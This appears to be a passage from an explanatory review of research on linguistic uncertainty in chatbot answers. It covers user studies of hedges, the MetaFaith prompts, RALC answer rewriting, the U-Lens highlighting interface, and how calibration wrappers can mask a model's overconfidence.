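A targeted hedge could save the constant checkers effort by showing them which answers they can safely accept, and it could prompt those who never check to check the hedged answers. These two effects could cancel out in an average across all users. A standing caveat doesn't help the constant checkers, and the people who never checked had probably seen many such caveats already.

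Participants did check more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. This belief was also the strongest predictor of disagreement with the chatbot's answer, stronger than whether the answer was wrong. It helped people reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones. Hedges may work partly by creating the same belief. If so, hedging a right answer should make people more likely to reject it, as seemed to happen in the puzzle experiment.

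More checking is not enough on its own, either. Participants who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate. Participants who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, but this may reflect differences between participants, since the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web pages conflict, so a search could easily turn up a page that supported the chatbot's mistake.

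### Whose doubt it appears to be

None of these experiments compares the same words presented as an added disclaimer and as the model's own statement. In the medical and puzzle experiments, the researchers wrote every hedge and presented it as the AI's own. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the models were instructed to write the hedges. The closest comparison is between "I'm not sure" and "It's unclear", but the wording differs and both phrases appeared inside the AI's reply.

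There is some evidence that people care about where a hedge comes from. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. A majority, 102, said the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few attributed the hedge to a company's motives. One wrote that the system wanted "to absolve it of responsibility", and another wrote that its programming did not allow it to give medical advice without a caveat. Someone who explains hedges this way has no reason to doubt a hedged answer more than an unhedged one.

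A direct test would show all participants the same answers with the same hedges, but tell half that the model wrote the hedges and half that the company's software added them. It would also have to vary whether the hedges matched the chance of error, and tell participants whether they did. Otherwise, people might trust the model's hedges more only because they assume that a model hedges when it is unsure and that a company hedges everything.

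## External systems that fit the hedge to each answer

In the puzzle experiment, the most useful hedges came from experimenters who knew which moves were wrong. A company running a chatbot lacks that knowledge, but it can estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong and fit the caution to that estimate. It can do this without retraining the model, by instructing the model to hedge, rewriting finished answers or marking doubtful passages on the screen.

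### Instructing the model to hedge

An instruction is the easiest of these wrappers to add. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the wording of 16 models' answers matched the models' confidence on ten sets of questions covering obscure facts, science, mathematics and reading. Under an ordinary prompt, the models' average cMFG (the faithfulness score that counts every level of confidence equally) was between 0.36 and 0.54. Most answers sounded certain, regardless of the model's confidence.

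The team then simply told the model that, if it was uncertain, it should "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". Three other wordings, including an instruction to express doubt as a human would, worked about equally well.

MetaFaith's own prompts are more elaborate and draw on the psychology of metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking. The team had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that describe the model as having an accurate sense of its own certainty. The prompts also list hedges with the probabilities people attach to them, such as 92% for "almost certain", 69% for "probably" and 11% for "highly unlikely". Fourteen models answered the questions with the plain instruction alone, and again with one of these system prompts added.

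| Model | Faithfulness, plain instruction | Faithfulness, MetaFaith | Accuracy, plain instruction | Accuracy, MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.53 | 0.65 | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.64 | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 35% | 43% |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.46 | 0.67 | 32% | 28% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.39 | 0.63 | 49% | 50% |
| Average of all 14 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 40% | 41% |

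All 14 models became more faithful, by 0.07 to 0.24. But a model that made every answer sound 80% certain would also score 0.66, so the averages can't show how much of the improvement came from hedging doubtful answers and how much from sounding less certain about everything.

Three graduate students who compared answers written under the two prompts also preferred MetaFaith's 83% of the time. For each question, they saw three answers from each prompt, so they could notice when a model contradicted itself and judge whether its hedges fitted. A chatbot user normally sees only one answer and can't make that comparison.

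The list of hedges alone achieved much of the same effect as the metacognitive description, which Liu and colleagues regard as crucial. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the plain instruction. Adding only the list raised the score to between 0.68 and 0.69, adding only the description raised it to 0.72, and adding both raised it to 0.75. A developer could try the list first, since it is short and easy to check.

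Accuracy rose for nine models, fell for four and stayed the same for one. It would have stayed the same for all of them if the prompts had changed only the wording. Another model graded the answers, so some of the small changes may come from how it graded hedged answers. The rise from 35% to 43% for Qwen2.5 7B probably means that many of its answers changed in substance.

An instruction to hedge can remove the answer. Asked who wrote *The New Troy*, GPT-4o mini under the plain instruction replied that the author was uncertain and the title might refer to various works. The correct answer was Alexandre Dumas. The model's 20 repeated answers were similarly evasive, so its reply counted as fully confident by the team's measure. A company that adds caution through a prompt therefore has to retest the answers as well as the tone.

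### Rewriting the finished answer

A rewriting step starts from a finished answer, so a company can compare the text before and after. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes one such step, called RALC, which estimates the model's confidence, corrects that estimate using earlier answers, looks up hedges that express the corrected figure, and rewrites the answer with them.

The question about *To Serve and Protect* illustrates this, with invented figures. The model answers the question 20 times. Another model groups the answers by meaning, and 19 of them name KVOS. RALC takes the first of those 19 as the answer to deliver.

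RALC represents the model's confidence as a Beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. Its mean is α / (α + β), and for a given mean, the curve is narrower when α + β is larger. Here α is 19, the number of answers that agree, and β is 1, so the mean is 0.95.

The next step corrects the mean using earlier questions whose right answers the developer knows. If *m* is the mean before the correction and *m′* the mean after it, the formula (known as Platt scaling) is

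ln(m′ / (1 − m′)) = w × ln(m / (1 − m)) + b

The developer picks the *w* and *b* that best fit the earlier results. If *w* is 0.5 and *b* is −1.07, a mean of 0.95 becomes 0.60. If only 13 of 20 samples agreed on an answer, its mean would fall from 0.65 to 0.32. RALC keeps α + β at 20, so the corrected distribution for KVOS has an α of 12 and a β of 8.

RALC then searches a list of hedges, each with its own Beta distribution. To build the list, the researchers had a model work each hedge into 20 versions of statements that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small language models, standing in for human readers, rated each sentence three times for how certain it sounded. The more the ratings for a hedge varied, the wider its distribution.

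Suppose "I think" has an α of 3 and a β of 2, while "more likely than not" has an α of 11 and a β of 8. The mean for "I think" is 0.60, but its distribution is much wider than the target. RALC would rank "more likely than not" higher because its mean of 0.58 is close enough and its shape matches better. RALC shortlists the 30 hedges with the nearest means, then keeps the five with the nearest shapes. A model receives those five hedges and the original answer, with instructions to preserve the answer's meaning. The user might then read "It was more likely than not KVOS."

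The comparison of shapes has a weak basis here. The sum α + β reflects how much readers agree on a hedge's meaning, but for an answer it is just the number of samples, which is 20 for every question.

The researchers tested RALC with five open-weight models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) and TruthfulQA. They fitted the correction on the first 30% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They also tried other confidence signals, including how certain the original wording sounded to the three rating models. The table gives averages across the five models. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

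| Questions | Measure | Original answers | Plain instruction to hedge | RALC using original wording | RALC using repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Calibration error | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| MMLU | AUROC | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Calibration error | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
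| TruthfulQA | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

When RALC used only the original wording, it reduced calibration error by about 40% on each set but hardly changed AUROC. A standing caveat can have the same effect.

With repeated answers, RALC improved both measures. The higher AUROC came from the repeated answers themselves, because the correction formula keeps answers in the same order of confidence as long as *w* is positive. Agreement among the repeated answers had an AUROC of about 0.65 on each set, and the original wording conveyed little or none of that information on MMLU and SQuAD 2.0.

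The results depend on simulated readers. The same three models rated the hedges for the list and then judged the rewritten answers, so RALC could have chosen phrases that suit these models better than they suit people, although the models' ratings correlated well with human ratings on a separate set of sentences (0.85). An AUROC between 0.59 and 0.66 also means that many hedges would be attached to correct answers, and people in the puzzle experiment appeared to reject more correct moves when hedges were misplaced.

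RALC also requires a lot of computation. The version with repeated answers needs about 22 model calls per question instead of one: 20 to sample answers, one to group them and one to rewrite. Liu and colleagues note that ten samples are usually enough in similar methods, which would roughly halve the number of calls.

### Locating doubt in a long answer

A single hedge does little to help a reader find several errors in a long answer. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that leaves the model's text unchanged but highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as statements that may conflict with each other. A panel beside the answer lists these items, with the most doubtful first. Each item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it, for example by searching the web.

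To rank most of the items, the team fitted a formula to records of past errors. GPT-5.4 searched the web and judged whether each of 7,059 words, sentences and passages from 150 long answers by Qwen3-8B was supported. The formula predicts those judgements from the model's token probabilities, the length of the text and whether it is a word, a sentence or a passage. In cross-validation its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for a rule-of-thumb score. The team fitted the formula as though supported and unsupported items were equally common, so its output is only for ranking and is not a calibrated chance of error.

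Eighteen people tested U-Lens by checking a long answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate. They could make only five checks. Each person did the task once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same formula.

| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
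| Checks spent on text without an error (of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements. Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration with U-Lens. The experiment compared two targeted cautions based on the same signal, so it shows that display design matters, but not how either display compares with plain text.

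The share of correct judgements was surprisingly low, given that participants would have been right about 97% of the time if they had called every item they checked with U-Lens wrong. U-Lens helped them mainly to locate errors, rather than to confirm them.

Six participants worried that the highlights broke up their reading or drew attention away from the rest of the text. One said of an unmarked sentence that contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". This resembles the implied truth effect, although Mei and colleagues did not measure whether people believed unmarked errors more.

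### Reporting the model's confidence or correcting it

In the invented example, the model was 95% sure of KVOS, and RALC's correction lowered that to 60%. Suppose the correction is accurate, so that answers this model gives with 95% confidence are right 60% of the time. A *faithful* hedge, which matches the model's confidence, would be "almost certainly KVOS". A *corrective* hedge, which matches its accuracy, would be "more likely than not". As long as the model is overconfident, no wording can match both its confidence and its accuracy. Here the faithful hedge overstates the model's accuracy by 35 percentage points, and the corrective hedge understates its confidence by the same amount.

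MetaFaith aims for faithful hedges and RALC for corrective ones. The paper on RALC also uses "faithfulness" as the name of one of its scores, but that score measures how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right. It therefore compares the wording with the facts, not with the model's confidence.

Methods that improve the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy can lower cMFG. Liu and colleagues tested one such method, Fact-and-Reflection, which prompts a model to list relevant facts and reflect on them. Across four models and four sets of questions, it lowered cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. But temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities to fit its accuracy, raised cMFG in half of the 16 cases.

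The corrective figure is more useful to a user deciding whether to check an answer. Suppose it is worth checking any answer with more than a 20% chance of error. The faithful hedge implies a 5% chance, so the user would accept the answer, but the real chance is 40%. The faithful figure is more useful to a developer who wants to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will repeat its answer or abstain.

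### What records of past errors can correct

An external system can use records of a model's earlier answers to estimate how often it is right. If a company has checked 1,000 answers that the model gave with 95% confidence, and 600 were right, it can tell users that such answers are right about 60% of the time. The model itself may have no internal signal that corresponds to the 60%, for example if it has learned common misconceptions.

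The correction gives all 1,000 answers the same figure, so it cannot separate the 600 right answers from the 400 wrong ones. More detailed records could help. Suppose half of the answers are about geography, where 90% are right, and half are about old television programmes, where 30% are right. If the wrapper reports each topic's figure, its AUROC among these answers rises from 0.5 to 0.81. The model was equally confident on both topics, so the wrapper added information that the model's confidence lacked.

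Corrections based on past records work less well on new kinds of question. RALC's correction reduced calibration error on SQuAD 2.0 by 31% when fitted on MMLU, compared with 59% when fitted on SQuAD 2.0 itself. The models' confidence, measured by repeated answers, exceeded their accuracy by 18 percentage points on MMLU and 33 points on SQuAD 2.0, so the correction from MMLU was too weak.

It still helped because the models were overconfident on both sets. On a topic where the model is 95% sure and right 95% of the time, the correction from the KVOS example would lower the stated figure to 60%, which is 35 points too low. On a topic where only 20% of such answers are right, the user would still see 60%. The wording would look equally careful in both cases, and the user could not tell that the records did not apply.

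### What a corrected answer can hide

A corrective wrapper changes the text the user sees but doesn't make the model less overconfident. In the SQuAD 2.0 test, the models' average confidence, measured from repeated answers, was 88%, while their accuracy was 56%. RALC reduced the calibration error of the delivered text to 0.13. Anyone who examined only that text would think the system was fairly well calibrated, although the models were still about 32 points too confident.

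The fault that the wrapper hides still matters when another company builds on the same model without the wrapper. It also matters when the model acts on its own confidence before any rewriting, for example when it decides whether to search the web or abstain. GPT-4o's confidence strongly predicted whether it would abstain, and correcting the wording afterward could not have changed that choice.

Prompts have the same limit. The models that averaged 0.66 with MetaFaith's prompts scored much lower without any instruction to hedge, and a developer who connects to one of them directly gets the unprompted behaviour. Published scores for a model with a careful system prompt are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with a different prompt.

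An average can hide the fault even within one product. Suppose the model is 35 points too confident throughout a company's test, and the wrapper has good records for 90% of the questions and none for the rest. The wrapper removes the error where it has records and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The average error falls to 3.5 points, but users who ask the uncovered questions still face an error of 35 points.

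To detect this, developers can measure calibration and discrimination on the same questions before and after the wrapper. Before the wrapper, they need to measure how certain the original wording sounds and how confident the model is, based on repeated sampling of its answers. After the wrapper, they measure how certain the delivered wording sounds. They then compare each of the three measurements with whether the answers are correct, separately for question types that the records cover and those they don't.

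*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* includes part of this test. It measures the original wording, the repeated answers and the rewritten text, and includes some tests on new sets of questions. The table extends the same reasoning to other possible results. Its interpretations follow from the arithmetic of calibration and discrimination, not from an experiment that produced every pattern.

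| Calibration error after the wrapper | AUROC after the wrapper | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | About the same | The wrapper has corrected the average certainty, as a standing caveat can |
| Lower | Higher than for the original wording, but no higher than for repeated answers | The wrapper has put the model's existing signal into words |
| Lower | Higher than for repeated answers | The wrapper has added information, such as error rates by topic |
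| Lower | Lower | The wrapper has reduced overconfidence but buried some of the model's own hedges |
| Lower only on familiar question types | Any | The correction does not carry over to new questions |

Only the first row matches RALC's results with the original wording, and the second row broadly matches its results with repeated answers. To find out whether the delivered wording helps users, researchers would also have to show both versions to people and record which answers they check or accept.

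Like a standing caveat, a wrapper's correction can become outdated, so developers would have to repeat the measurements whenever they changed the model.
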